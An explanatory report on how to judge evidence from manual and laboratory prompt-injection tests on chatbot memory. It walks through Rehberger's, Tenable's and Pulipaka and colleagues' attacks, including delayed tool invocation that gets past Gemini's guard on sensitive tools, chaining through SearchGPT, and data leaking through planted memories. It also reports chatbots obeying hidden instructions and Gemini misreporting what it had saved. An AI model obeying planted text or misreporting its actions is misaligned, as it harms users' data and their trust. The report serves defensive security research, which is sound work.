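# Evidence standards for manual prompt injection tests on deployed chatbots

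## What a prompt injection is and what a test on a live chatbot involves

A prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its user's or developer's. People test for it by hand on live chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Copilot. They plant instructions in a web page or document, ask the chatbot to read it, and check whether it follows them. Many of these tests target the chatbot's long-term memory, which keeps facts about a user from one conversation to the next. A memory injection is a prompt injection that makes the chatbot save a false or hostile entry in that memory; many researchers call it memory poisoning. Manual tests cost little and exercise the real product. It is less clear what they can establish, because the tester sees only part of the system and usually makes only a few attempts.

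### Direct and indirect injection

In a direct prompt injection, the attacker types the instruction to the model, as when a customer tries to get a company's support bot to ignore the company's instructions. *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations* (2025) defines an indirect prompt injection as one where the attacker embeds the instruction in an outside source, such as an email or a web page, that the model reads while answering someone else's request. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiter whose software uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it, and the model acts on the line as if the recruiter had written it.

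Prompt injection is possible because of how a chatbot assembles its input. The developer writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the product places before every conversation. When the user sends a message, the product joins the system prompt, any stored memories, the message and the text of any attached document into one sequence of tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. The model then predicts the tokens that follow, one at a time. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) describes the input as "a single stream of text" and observes that the model cannot tell which part came from which source. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) notes that the same layers of the network process all of it, with no hard boundary between instructions and data.

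Databases once had a similar weakness. In an SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers fixed this with parameterised queries, which prevent the database from running the user's input as a command. David C argues that language models have no equivalent, since they only ever predict the next token, and that developers may never fully fix the weakness. Developers can train models to prioritise the user's and developer's instructions, and can mark outside text as data. Both measures make an attack less likely to succeed but don't rule it out. So the same planted page may work on one attempt and fail on the next, as the security researcher Johann Rehberger found with some of the attacks in *ChatGPT: Hacking Memories with Prompt Injection* (Embrace The Red, 2024).

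### How an attack passes through memory

Chatbot memory works in four steps: the system writes an entry, stores it, retrieves it in a later conversation, and uses it in composing an answer. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, put this in two lines of notation. Let M be the memory bank, U what the user submits (a question plus any attached document), and W the process that writes memories. After the conversation the bank is

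M′ = M ∪ W(U, M)

that is, the old entries plus whatever W added. In a later conversation with a new input U′, the answer is

y = G(U′, R(U′, M′))

where R picks entries out of the bank and G is the language model that generates the reply. The document is part of U. Whoever controls the document can therefore influence W, and through it the bank, without any access to the user's account.

Products implement W and R differently. For W, the model may call a memory tool during a conversation, or a separate program may extract facts from the conversation afterwards. For R, some systems give the model every stored entry, some select the entries closest in meaning to the new question, and some have a second model choose.

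In an invented example, the owner of an online garden shop called Tansy Lane publishes a page on pruning roses and hides in it an instruction for any chatbot to record the shop as the reader's favourite. A user, Mina, asks her chatbot to summarise the page. The chatbot gives her a sound summary, but it also saves Tansy Lane to its memory as her favourite garden shop. The entry stays there among her real preferences after she closes the page. Three weeks later, she asks where to buy secateurs. The system retrieves the entry, and the reply lists Tansy Lane first.

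Pulipaka and colleagues count such an attack as successful only if the system writes the intended entry, a later conversation retrieves it, and the chatbot's answer or action then shifts the way the attacker wanted. Mina's case could have failed at any of these steps. The chatbot might have summarised the page and saved nothing. If she had asked only about her tax return, a system that selects entries by relevance might never have fetched this one. If she had asked for the cheapest secateurs, the model might have had the entry in its input and still ranked the shops by price.

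The formal version scores each condition as 0 or 1 and multiplies the three scores, so the attack fails if any condition fails. Success rates can be multiplied in the same way if each is measured only on the cases that passed the previous stage. Suppose, with made-up figures, that the page gets its entry written 80% of the time, later conversations retrieve half of the written entries, and half of the retrieved entries change an answer. The full attack then succeeds 20% of the time. A tester who looks only at the memory list would report 80%, which correctly measures how often the entry is written but overstates how often the attack affects Mina. When Pulipaka and colleagues measured each stage, they found that retrieval and use depended heavily on whether the later question was related to the subject of the entry.

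### Model, simulation and product

A tester can send text directly to a model through its application programming interface (API), which developers use to build software on the model. The tester controls the entire input, can repeat a request thousands of times, and knows which model name she requested. But a test through the API leaves out much of the chatbot. For example, Anthropic, the maker of Claude, starts every conversation in its apps with a system prompt, and according to Anthropic's *System prompts*, updates to that prompt do not apply to the API.

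To study a product's behaviour at laboratory scale, researchers build a simulated assistant from the real model and a reconstructed harness, meaning everything around the model that controls how documents, tools and memories reach it. For ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, Pulipaka and colleagues started from system prompts that others had extracted and circulated. To learn how each product presents an uploaded file to its model, they uploaded eight test files to each live chatbot and asked it to describe what it received. Claude described text wrapped in labelled tags, ChatGPT described raw text without a visible wrapper, and Gemini described a structured record with excerpts. Each chatbot's descriptions agreed across two sessions, which is some evidence that they are accurate, but a chatbot can give the same wrong answer twice. The circulated Gemini prompts showed no comparable tool for writing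 memories, so the researchers supplied a simple one. They list their reliance on leaked and inferred prompts among the study's limitations.

A test on a deployed chatbot covers the whole product that users interact with, including the model, system prompt, tools, filters, memory and interface. The manual tester opens an account, publishes a web page, makes an ordinary request and records what happens. She doesn't have to guess how the harness works because she is testing the real one, but she has little control over it, and each attempt takes minutes of her time.

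### What the tester can see

The tester can see the chatbot's replies, any notice that its memory has changed, and whatever view of the memory the product offers. In 2024, Rehberger treated ChatGPT's "Memory updated" notice as the main sign that something had gone wrong, and clicked through it to see what the chatbot had stored.

Replies are the weakest of these kinds of evidence. When Pulipaka and colleagues tried their attacks by hand on live sites, Gemini sometimes replied that it had saved a memory, but none appeared in the list of saved memories. In other runs it replied that it could not form memories, although the feature was on. Scoring the replies would therefore have given different results from scoring the list, even for the same conversations.

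The list is better evidence, but what it shows depends on the product and the date. In 2024, ChatGPT wrote saved memories during the conversation and displayed them as separate items. OpenAI's *Dreaming* (2026) announced a system in which a background process synthesises memory from many past chats and the user reviews a summary of it. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, that summary may omit details, and the Sources panel that can appear under a reply may not show every factor behind the reply. On this version, ChatGPT's memory could include Tansy Lane even if the summary Mina sees doesn't mention it. She would learn more by asking for a garden shop in a new conversation, then asking the same question from an account where the chatbot had never read the page. The second account matters because the chatbot might recommend Tansy Lane without having read the page.

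Claude saves individual topics while the user chats, according to Anthropic's *How does Claude’s memory work?*. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic updates Claude’s memory to enhance customization and protect sensitive topics* reported in August 2026 that users can inspect, edit and delete what Claude remembers topic by topic, so a tester can also check these memories. Whether Claude creates them depends on account settings. Memory is on by default for individual plans, but members of Team and Enterprise accounts have to turn it on, according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*. ChatGPT's temporary chats never create memories, so a memory injection that fails in one is not evidence about whether the chatbot resists such attacks.

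### What stays hidden

Most of the system prompt is hidden from testers. Anthropic publishes one version of Claude's core prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. In September 2026 the software developer Simon Willison asked Claude about an instruction missing from the published text, and Claude described further blocks covering tools, past chats and the memory system. This is weak evidence about what the blocks contain, because a chatbot's account of its own input can be wrong, but it fits Anthropic's statement that the published prompt covers only some chats. The unpublished part may well matter most in a test of memory.

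Filters are even harder to observe. Microsoft lists prompt filtering, which detects and blocks known injection patterns, among Copilot's protections, but a user who sees an attack fail cannot tell whether a filter stopped it. The user also cannot see exactly which version of the model answered, because a provider can change the model or anything around it without changing the name in the menu. OpenAI released its new memory system first to paying users in the United States and only later elsewhere, so two people testing "ChatGPT memory" in the same week may have tested different systems. In February 2026, Microsoft said that several previously reported behaviours could no longer be reproduced in Copilot.

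All this makes failures harder to interpret than successes. If the Tansy Lane entry appears in the memory list after the chatbot has read the page, and Mina never mentioned the shop, then the injection got through that day, whatever filters the product had. Rehberger warns that ChatGPT sometimes calls its tools at random, so a careful tester also runs a copy of the page without the hidden line. If no entry appears, the tester can't tell from the screen whether the model ignored the hidden line, the tool that fetches web pages dropped it before the model saw it, or a filter caught it.

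### Trials, success rates and five claims

A trial is one attempt at an attack from a defined starting state, scored as success or failure. For Tansy Lane, the starting state might be an account with memory switched on but empty, a new conversation, and the same page and request in each trial. Emptying the memory takes some care because deleting a ChatGPT conversation does not necessarily delete a memory saved from it, and OpenAI cautions that deletions can take time to take effect.

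A test also needs a judge, the person, rule or model that decides whether a trial succeeded. Pulipaka and colleagues count a trial as a success only if the saved entry matches the attacker's intended meaning, so an entry recording that Mina read an article by Tansy Lane would not count.

The attack success rate is the share of trials that succeed, or the share of attack goals met, under a stated rule for success. The two figures can differ greatly. If a tester tries to plant ten different false entries, five times each, and 8 of the 50 trials succeed, the rate per trial is 16%. If those 8 successes cover six of the ten entries, and a goal counts as met when any attempt works, the rate per goal is 60%.

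Writers use results like these to support five claims, and each needs different evidence:

1. The attack is possible. One well-documented success is enough. Security researchers call this a proof of concept, a demonstration that an attack worked at least once under stated conditions.
2. The attack works at a certain rate. This takes repeated trials from the same starting state, with the failures counted and the rule for success fixed beforehand.
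3. The attack works better here than there, for example on one chatbot than on another, or before an update than after it. This takes two rates measured in the same way, with enough trials to tell a real difference from luck.
4. People are attempting the attack in the world. The evidence has to come from outside the test: planted instructions found on public web pages, or telemetry, the records that security products and chatbot providers collect from real use. Microsoft found attempts of this kind in links that companies had published to promote themselves.
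5. The attack has done harm. Here an investigator has to follow a planted instruction through a real user's chatbot to an answer or action that cost somebody something.

*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* distinguishes the presence of an injection from the success of an attack, and the same distinction separates the fourth and fifth claims. A search that found the hidden line on a thousand gardening pages would show that shops were trying it, but not whether any chatbot had ever saved the entry. A tester who got the entry saved in 45 of 50 trials would still not know whether any shop does this. To show harm, someone would have to find a real person in Mina's position, who had the entry in her chatbot's memory and bought secateurs that she would otherwise have bought for less elsewhere.

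## Single demonstrations on live chatbots

Johann Rehberger began testing ChatGPT's memory soon after OpenAI released the feature in April 2024. He wanted to know whether text from a third party could make ChatGPT save something its user had never asked it to remember. On his blog, Embrace The Red, he described getting such text into a conversation through a document in a connected cloud drive, an uploaded image or a web page.

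### Rehberger's tests of ChatGPT

Rehberger's post starts with the connected document. He had just noticed a new feature that lets ChatGPT read files from Google Drive and OneDrive. He wrote his instructions in a Google Doc and referred to it in a conversation, and ChatGPT saved each bullet point as a separate memory. He showed the new entries in the memory list, then opened a new conversation in which ChatGPT recalled and used them. He also filmed a more elaborate version in which he hid the instructions inside a longer document. A simple injection could delete every memory in the account, and he was able to add dozens of false ones at once.

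Prompt injection through an image also worked, and was the earliest of his demonstrations to succeed. His evidence is a video in which he asks ChatGPT to analyse an image and ChatGPT writes memories as a result.

Rehberger's first attempts to inject instructions through web pages failed. ChatGPT connected to his server and retrieved his page, but it did not call the memory tool. Injections through the browsing tool had been easy in the past, so he suspected that OpenAI had quietly added a defence. The defence might have been a fixed rule in the software that disabled the memory tool once a conversation contained outside text, which no choice of words could get around. Or the model might only have become less likely to obey planted instructions, perhaps because a second model was checking for them.

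Rehberger tested this by changing the wording. In one version of the page, he instructed ChatGPT to create an image and then save a memory. ChatGPT often created images when a page contained an instruction to do so. In another version, he instructed it to call the memory tool only later in the conversation, after the user had typed a particular word. Both versions caused ChatGPT to save memories, which ruled out the fixed rule, but the second model remained his guess.

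The version with the image did not work every time, but it had worked "at least 2-3 times". The delayed version had worked a few times but was "flaky". He didn't say how many times he had tried either one. In a follow-up post, Embrace The Red's *Automatic Tool Invocation when Browsing with ChatGPT*, he reported pages that added or deleted memories "close to 100%" of the time, again without a count. He described the wording of these pages as unsophisticated. Other security researchers had told him that their older browsing attacks had also stopped working, so the early failures were probably not limited to his account.

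### Gemini and Tenable's findings

Rehberger next tested Google's Gemini, which generally avoids calling sensitive tools while it processes outside text. This protection seemed to cover its memory tool, but in February 2025 he published a way around it in Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*. He uploaded a document about Albert Einstein that contained a hidden instruction and asked for a summary. Gemini wrote a normal summary, but the hidden instruction made it add an instruction to save false personal details if the user gave a common short reply, and a question that invited such a reply. When Rehberger answered the question, Gemini saved the details as though he had asked it to. He showed the entries on Gemini's page of saved information, asked Gemini his age as a check, and published a video. He did not report how many attempts he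 had made.

*HackedGPT* (November 2025), by the security company Tenable, describes seven vulnerabilities and attack techniques in ChatGPT, the last of which is a memory injection. Tenable's researchers concluded that ChatGPT opens web pages through a separate model, SearchGPT, which cannot see the user's memories. For example, they stored a preference for emojis in memory, and SearchGPT's replies ignored it. This separation should keep a hostile page from reaching the memory directly, but ChatGPT still reads SearchGPT's reply. The researchers planted instructions on a page that made SearchGPT end its reply with instructions for ChatGPT. ChatGPT followed them and saved a memory that made it leak private information in later replies.

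Tenable's opening summary attributes the vulnerabilities to "the latest GPT-5 model", but the researchers confirmed only "several" of the findings on ChatGPT 5. Three of the four full demonstrations have a caption for ChatGPT 5, while the memory demonstration has one only for ChatGPT 4o. The memory technique was also older than the publication date suggests. Tenable had sent OpenAI a full report on 30 December 2024, according to its *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT*. A reader in November 2025 therefore had good evidence that the memory attack had worked on ChatGPT 4o, but no published demonstration that it worked on the newer model.

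### What one success proves

One counterexample is enough to refute a claim that something cannot happen. Rehberger relied on this when working out why browsing had failed. If a fixed rule had disabled the memory tool, no page could have triggered it, so two or three successes ruled out such a rule even though he had not counted the failures. Tenable's demonstration likewise refuted the idea that a separate browsing model keeps web pages away from a user's memory.

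A single success can also show that a fix is incomplete. Tenable had found that clicking a link could open ChatGPT and immediately submit a prompt, including one to save a memory. On 30 April 2025, OpenAI told Tenable that a fix had reached all users. Six days later, Tenable found that the problem persisted, according to its *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface* (2025). OpenAI asked for more information and then made further changes.

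One success says almost nothing about how often an attack works. Suppose an attack succeeds on 2% of attempts and a patient tester tries it 50 times. The probability that she sees at least one success is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64

A tester who retries an attack enough times will more likely than not record a genuine success, even if the attack nearly always fails. Another tester, whose attack works 98% of the time, will probably record a similar success on his first try. Viewers can't tell from the two videos which attack is more reliable.

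The number of successes is of little use without the number of attempts. Rehberger's "2-3 times" could mean three successes in four attempts or three in thirty. Even an attack that succeeds three times out of three may have a true success rate well below 100%. His "close to 100%" is more informative because it estimates a rate, but readers can't judge its precision without a count. These gaps don't weaken his conclusion that the attacks were possible, but they make his posts an unsound basis for comparing ChatGPT with Gemini or estimating a user's risk.

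A single failure proves even less. An attack that works half the time will fail on half of first attempts. One failure refutes only the claim that the attack works every time, which few people claim about prompt injection. Rehberger's browsing tests show how misleading failures can be. If he had stopped after his usual pages failed, he could have reported that ChatGPT's browsing tool did not write memories, and other researchers' experience would have seemed to support him. A modest change of wording produced successes, and his later pages worked nearly every time. His early failures were much weaker evidence about untested pages than about the ones he had tried.

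### What makes a single success credible

All this assumes that the planted instruction caused the apparent success. An entry in the memory list that seems new might have been there before the test, or the chatbot might have saved it without the instruction. A tester can rule out most such explanations with little effort.

She should start with a clean account, one with no saved memories or earlier chats on the subject. If Mina had praised Tansy Lane to her chatbot a month earlier, the entry might have come from that conversation. Existing memories can also interfere with an attack. Rehberger noticed that one of his pages might fail when the account already held memories, and he supplied another that worked more reliably in that case. A clean account makes the cause of an entry easier to identify, but it may make the attack look easier than it would be against someone who has used the chatbot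 for years.

She also needs to give the chatbot the same request with a harmless control page, the copy without the hidden line. One reason is the random tool calls that Rehberger warned about. Another is that ChatGPT very often saves memories without being told to, as later research on ordinary chats found. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, examined 2,050 memory entries from the exported chats of ChatGPT users. They searched the message before each entry for words such as "remember", "store" and "save", and found an explicit request in only 84 (4%). Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, used a similar method on chats donated by 1,057 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and classed more than 95% of memory updates as automatic.

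Some of the entries that Dash and colleagues describe resemble those a memory injection might plant. One user asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT saved that the user liked Nirvana. Another uploaded a file and asked for a cover letter, and ChatGPT saved the user's name, apparently from the file. Either process could produce a Tansy Lane entry without an attack. For example, Mina might ask for a summary of the shop's page, and ChatGPT might save that she likes the shop.

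Neither study measured how often this happens with an ordinary web page. The researchers studied people's everyday chats and classified each entry by what the user had typed. They would have counted an entry as automatic even if a hidden instruction in a document had caused it. A tester therefore can't use the 95% or 96% as a false alarm rate and has to run the control page herself.

One control run isn't enough when the planted entry is plausible. If the harmless page produced the Tansy Lane entry 20% of the time, a single control run would still be clean four times out of five. Ten clean runs in a row would be much better evidence, since they would happen only about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). The tester needs fewer control runs if she plants something the chatbot would never infer from the page. The false details in the Gemini test included an age of 102, which Gemini could hardly have inferred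 from an article about Einstein, so a control would have added little. But a company promoting itself wants an entry that looks natural, so a test of that kind of attack depends heavily on its control. Neither Rehberger nor Tenable reported a control.

The tester should show the saved entry and, separately, show the chatbot using it in a new conversation. In the original conversation, the planted text is still part of the model's input, so a correct answer there doesn't show that anything came from memory. Rehberger used a new conversation in his ChatGPT test. His written account of the Gemini test doesn't specify whether he asked about his age in a new conversation, so the saved-information page is the stronger evidence there. A new conversation is also less conclusive on ChatGPT than it was in 2024, because OpenAI updated the product in April 2025 to draw on past chats as well as the list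 of saved memories. A planted fact that turns up in a new conversation may now have come from the old chat itself. A user would be misled either way, but a tester who wants to know which part of the product failed also needs to see the entry.

A recording lets other people check the order of events and whether the tester typed anything that could have prompted the chatbot to save a memory. It does not show attempts the tester didn't publish.

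The last safeguard is for someone else to repeat the test. Rehberger made this easy by putting his test pages online and inviting readers to try them. Other teams have since reported similar effects. *ZombieAgent*, by the security company Radware, describes a shared file that wrote instructions into ChatGPT's memory. This supports the general claim that files can do this, but Radware used its own attack rather than repeating Rehberger's test. Citations of the original test are easier to mistake for confirmation. Nassi, Cohen and Yair include memory poisoning in their catalogue of attacks on Gemini, but they credit the demonstration to Rehberger and list it for completeness. Slashdot's *New Hack Uses Prompt Injection To Corrupt Gemini's Long-Term Memory* quotes an Ars Technica article about the same demonstration. Someone searching for evidence against Gemini could count Rehberger's report,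 the catalogue and the Slashdot post as three findings, although they all describe one demonstration.

### Safety issue or security vulnerability

Rehberger reported the ChatGPT memory attack to OpenAI in May 2024. OpenAI closed the report as a "Model Safety Issue" and did not treat it as a security vulnerability. Rehberger wrote that the issue had "nothing to do with 'model safety'". He considered the attack a plain breach of integrity, the security property that only authorised people can change a system's data. A stranger's document had added entries to his profile and could delete existing ones, and those changes would affect every later conversation.

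He also wrote that he would like to understand OpenAI's reasoning, so he seems to have received little explanation. The closest explanation is OpenAI's general policy on Bugcrowd, the platform that handles its bug reports. Under that policy, model safety issues do not belong in a bug bounty programme because they are not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" and often need substantial research. The policy makes an exception for issues with a further security impact that OpenAI can verify directly.

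OpenAI's argument is reasonable for prompt injection as a whole, since nobody knows how to stop language models from ever following planted instructions. It is less convincing for memory, because a product can ask the user to confirm before it saves anything from a conversation that contains outside text. Rehberger recommended controls of this kind, which would limit the damage without fixing the underlying weakness. The policy's examples of excluded issues are also not much like his case. Most involve users who get a model to produce forbidden or invented content, whereas in a memory injection a third party changes someone else's account.

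Rehberger's second report, sent in June 2024, fits the exception in OpenAI's policy. In it, the planted memory made ChatGPT's macOS app send the user's later messages and ChatGPT's replies to an outside server. OpenAI released a fix in September. According to Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, the fix closed the channel through which the data escaped, but websites and documents could still write memories. Tenable also reported a memory problem to OpenAI. Its advisory lists six requests for an update between January and March 2025, records no reply or explanation from OpenAI, and describes the problem as unpatched.

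Google assessed the Gemini attack as an abuse risk with low likelihood and low impact. Its reasons, given in the statement to Ars Technica that Slashdot reproduced, were that the attacker had to trick a user into summarising a hostile document and then responding to it, that Gemini's memory had only a limited effect on a session, and that the attack would not scale. Rehberger accepted that the attack resembled phishing, but replied that the effect on an individual could still be significant and that getting a user to continue a conversation was probably not difficult.

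Rehberger and Google disagreed partly about how often the attack would work, which neither had measured. Rehberger's demonstration showed that it could work on a user who opened the document and replied, but it couldn't show how many people would do so. Google published no figures to support its low estimate. The dispute about impact depends more on what a false memory leads to. An incorrect nickname is a nuisance, but a false medical fact could affect the advice someone gets. Google's abuse-risk label did not prevent repairs. According to Tenable's *Gemini Browsing Tool*, Google also gave that label to a later Tenable finding, in which Gemini's browsing tool leaked saved information, and then blocked the leak.

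In March, OpenAI (2026) opened a Safety Bug Bounty that pays for some findings that do not qualify as security vulnerabilities. It covers third-party prompt injections that reliably make an agent, such as ChatGPT's browsing agent, take a harmful action or leak a user's information. OpenAI still makes the distinction that Rehberger objected to. Its *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* directs prompt injection reports to the safety programme and security vulnerabilities to a separate one. The announcement does not mention memory, so it is unclear whether a false entry about a garden shop would count as harm. OpenAI also requires the attack to work at least half the time, which a single success cannot establish.

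## Laboratory experiments on memory injection

Most published success rates for memory injection come from simulated assistants, because a program can attack a simulated assistant hundreds of times from the same starting state. Pulipaka and colleagues ran such experiments on six models and measured the writing, retrieval and use of false entries separately.

### The design of the experiments

The researchers assembled 700 pairs, each with an ordinary document and a false memory to plant. The documents came from 15 sources, including news articles, court decisions, patents, emails and computer code. Each document came with a realistic question for the simulated user to ask about it.

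In 500 pairs, the false memory was a preference, belief or personal fact, such as liking one brand of cola more than another. These pairs had behaviour goals, which aim to change what a chatbot says. The Tansy Lane entry would belong to this group. In the other 200, the false memory was a standing instruction for an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with tools. These pairs had action goals, such as copying finished files to an outside address or weakening a security alert.

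The six models were OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. The researchers tested each with two memory designs. In the tool-based design, the model that reads the document also decides what to save. In the external-manager design, a second model, the manager, decides what to save after the conversation. The manager saw the user's question and the reply but not the document, so an attack could succeed only if the first model included the false fact in its reply.

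The attack came from an automated search in which one model proposed wordings for the hidden instruction, tried them on a small stand-in model and revised them based on the failures. The researchers ranked the 30 resulting candidates on two older Claude models and used the best one, changing only the false memory from pair to pair.

The researchers ran the whole search on a separate set of 125 pairs. If they had picked the winner by its score on the 700 test pairs, luck would have inflated that score. A manual tester has the same problem if she rewrites her page until it works and then counts those successes in her success rate.

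For comparison, the researchers tried a simpler attack from earlier work, which puts the false memory inside a fake user review at the end of the document.

### How often the assistant saved the false entry

The table gives Pulipaka and colleagues' figures for the share of trials in which the searched attack got the intended entry saved. A model acted as the judge. The figures after the ± sign give a 95% confidence interval, a range that allows for chance in which pairs were sampled.

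| Model | Behaviour goals, tool-based | Behaviour goals, external manager | Action goals, tool-based | Action goals, external manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% ± 0.7 | 80.4% ± 3.5 | 97.0% ± 2.5 | 61.5% ± 6.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% ± 0.3 | 75.0% ± 3.8 | 91.5% ± 3.8 | 46.5% ± 7.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% ± 4.2 | 13.6% ± 3.0 | 6.5% ± 3.5 | 5.5% ± 3.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% ± 2.7 | 54.2% ± 4.4 | 67.0% ± 6.5 | 59.0% ± 7.0 |
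| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% ± 1.9 | 78.8% ± 3.6 | 81.0% ± 5.5 | 65.0% ± 6.5 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% ± 1.7 | 86.4% ± 3.0 | 88.5% ± 5.2 | 82.5% ± 5.0 |

In the tool-based design, GPT-5.5 saved the false entry for 499 of the 500 behaviour goals, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved it for 321. Claude saved it for only 13 of 200 action goals. These differences are far too large to be due to chance. DeepSeek's figure is less certain than its interval suggests, because the paper's table gives 96.2% and an appendix gives 82.2%.

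The simpler attack gave a very different ranking. In the tool-based design, it achieved behaviour goals 3.0% of the time on GPT-5.4 and 4.2% on GPT-5.5, against 62.4% on Gemini and 79.0% on DeepSeek. GPT-5.5 was more vulnerable than Gemini to the searched attack, but a tester who had only the simpler one would have concluded that GPT-5.5 was much safer. Claude never saved an entry under the simpler attack in this design, but that is weak evidence of how it would respond to a better one.

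Because a simulation holds everything else fixed, it can also show which part of an attack matters. The researchers wrote 20 versions of the hidden instruction, combining five styles of wording with four layouts, and tried each on 30 pairs. On GPT-5.4, the most effective styles averaged 97.5% success and the least effective 2.5%. Layout changed the average by only 3.3 percentage points. Rehberger had found by trial and error that changing the wording could turn failure into success on ChatGPT, but he couldn't rule out the effect of other changes in the product between attempts.

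Careful manual testers use clean accounts, so the experiments also compared users with and without earlier memories. Half of the simulated users already had harmless memories when they opened the document. Pooled over several attacks and defences in the tool-based design, GPT-5.5 saved 28.4% of the false behaviour entries with earlier memories and 28.5% without them. For Claude, the figures were 9.5% and 12.9%. Starting from an empty memory therefore probably distorts the write rate only slightly for most models. Gemini was an exception in the external-manager design, where the rate was 39.0% with earlier memories and 19.0% without them. The researchers could not explain this difference.

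The external manager lowered the rate for every model, but the size of the drop depended on which model did the managing. In a smaller comparison of five managers, the rate across all six assistants ranged from 24.3% with Claude Haiku 4.5 to 63.8% with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The main experiments used Flash-Lite, so the external-manager rates in the table would probably be lower with most of the other managers.

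Failures are also easier to interpret in a simulation, because the researchers know that the hidden instruction reached the model. In the tool-based design, GPT-5.5 saved nothing for a behaviour goal in 478 cases, and in 463 of them it answered the user's question without mentioning the instruction. Claude saved nothing in 678 such cases and openly refused the instruction in 284 of them.

Pulipaka and colleagues also tested defences, and these results depended on the attack too. On Kimi, an optimised set of safety instructions in the system prompt cut the write rate for behaviour goals from 95.0% to 6.2%. When the researchers searched again for an attack wording with that type of defence in place, the new attack succeeded 64.6% of the time. A low success rate for an attack designed without knowledge of the defence is therefore weak evidence that the defence will stop other attacks.

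### Retrieval and use in later conversations

For the later stages, the researchers took 400 of the false memories and started new conversations without the original document. Half of the new requests were related to the false memory. For behaviour goals, the simulated user held a conversation of three to six turns. For action goals, the assistant worked on a task in a simulated workspace built with OpenClaw, an open-source agent. A separate model selected the stored memories relevant to each request.

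Planted entries had much more effect on related requests than on unrelated ones. For behaviour goals, the system retrieved the false entry for 90–95% of related requests, depending on the assistant, and for 3–8% of unrelated ones. Once the entry was in the model's input, it influenced the conversation in 42% (± 10) of related cases on GPT-5.4 and 85% (± 6.5) on DeepSeek, compared with 0–6% of unrelated cases. Agents used planted instructions more often, in 60–89% of related tasks and 6–17% of unrelated ones. The researchers' explanation is that a false preference looks like ordinary helpful context when the subject matches.

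The attack's success also depends on how the system retrieves memories. Some systems always fetch a fixed number of the memories closest in meaning to the request. In a store of 40–60 memories, fetching the closest 15 brought up the false behaviour entry for 34–44% of unrelated requests. Fetching only five reduced this to 3–6%. If a system gives the model every stored memory, the attack cannot fail at retrieval.

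Deciding whether a memory influenced a conversation is harder than checking what an assistant saved. For behaviour goals, the judge rated each conversation from 1 (no influence) to 4. The researchers counted any rating above 1 as use, so the false memory influenced 35.5% of Claude's 200 conversations, related and unrelated combined. The figure is 22.5% if only ratings of 3 and 4 count, meaning the memory materially shaped the answer.

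The judge's ratings agreed fairly well with human ratings, with a weighted kappa of 0.73 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). For action goals, which involve a more visible event, the judge was right 97.5% of the time. The use rates also include any answers that would have been the same without the false memory. For example, a chatbot may recommend a popular brand to someone with no stored preference for it.

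### Conditional and end-to-end rates

Pulipaka and colleagues gave two reasons for measuring the stages separately. The first was to find out where an attack fails, because a product that never saves the entry needs different work from one that saves it but doesn't use it. The second was sample size. If they had carried forward only the entries that each attack managed to plant, the later stages would have tested about a dozen action goals for Claude and nearly 200 for GPT-5.4.

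For the later stages, the researchers therefore bypassed the attack, asked each model directly to save the false memories, and used its own paraphrases. Where a model refused, they substituted a paraphrase from a more compliant one. Claude agreed to save only 56.5% of the action goals even when asked directly. Its 60% use rate for related tasks therefore measures how often Claude uses such a memory when it is already in the input, including memories it would have declined to save.

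This rate is conditional because it counts only cases that passed the earlier stages. For every model except DeepSeek, the researchers also measured an end-to-end rate, which counts every attempt, by following each planted entry through all the stages.

Take Claude Sonnet 4.6 with behaviour goals and related requests. There were 100 attempts. Claude saved the entry in 72 of them, the system later retrieved 63 of those 72, and 52 of the 63 changed the conversation. As rates, this is

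0.720 × 0.875 × 0.825 ≈ 0.520

or 52.0%. For action goals, Claude saved only 3 entries out of 100. The system retrieved all three and Claude acted on all three, so both conditional rates were 100% while the end-to-end rate was 3.0%.

The paper's abstract emphasizes that planted memories, once successfully retrieved, caused the intended action in 60–89% of evaluations. A hurried reader could mistake this conditional rate for the attack's overall success rate, which would overstate the result for Claude by a factor of 20. The introduction gives the same range as the rate of retrieval, but in the results table it is the rate of use.

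Multiplying rates from the separate experiments can also mislead. For Claude's behaviour goals with related requests, those rates were 64.2% for writing, 91% for retrieval and 69% for use. Their product is about 40%, well below the 52.0% that the researchers found when they followed the same entries through all three stages. Some of the difference may be chance, but the separate experiments used different sets of goals and included entries that the attack would have failed to plant.

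For related requests, the end-to-end rates on behaviour goals were 41.0% for GPT-5.4, 52.0% for Claude, 58.0% for GPT-5.5, 69.0% for Kimi and 73.9% for Gemini. On action goals, they were 60–66% for every model except Claude. For unrelated requests, no model exceeded 1.0% on behaviour goals or 5.0% on action goals.

GPT-5.5 and Claude differ much less here than in the table of write rates. GPT-5.5 saved nearly every false preference, while Claude saved fewer but used a larger share of them. With 100 attempts each, the remaining six-point gap could easily be due to chance.

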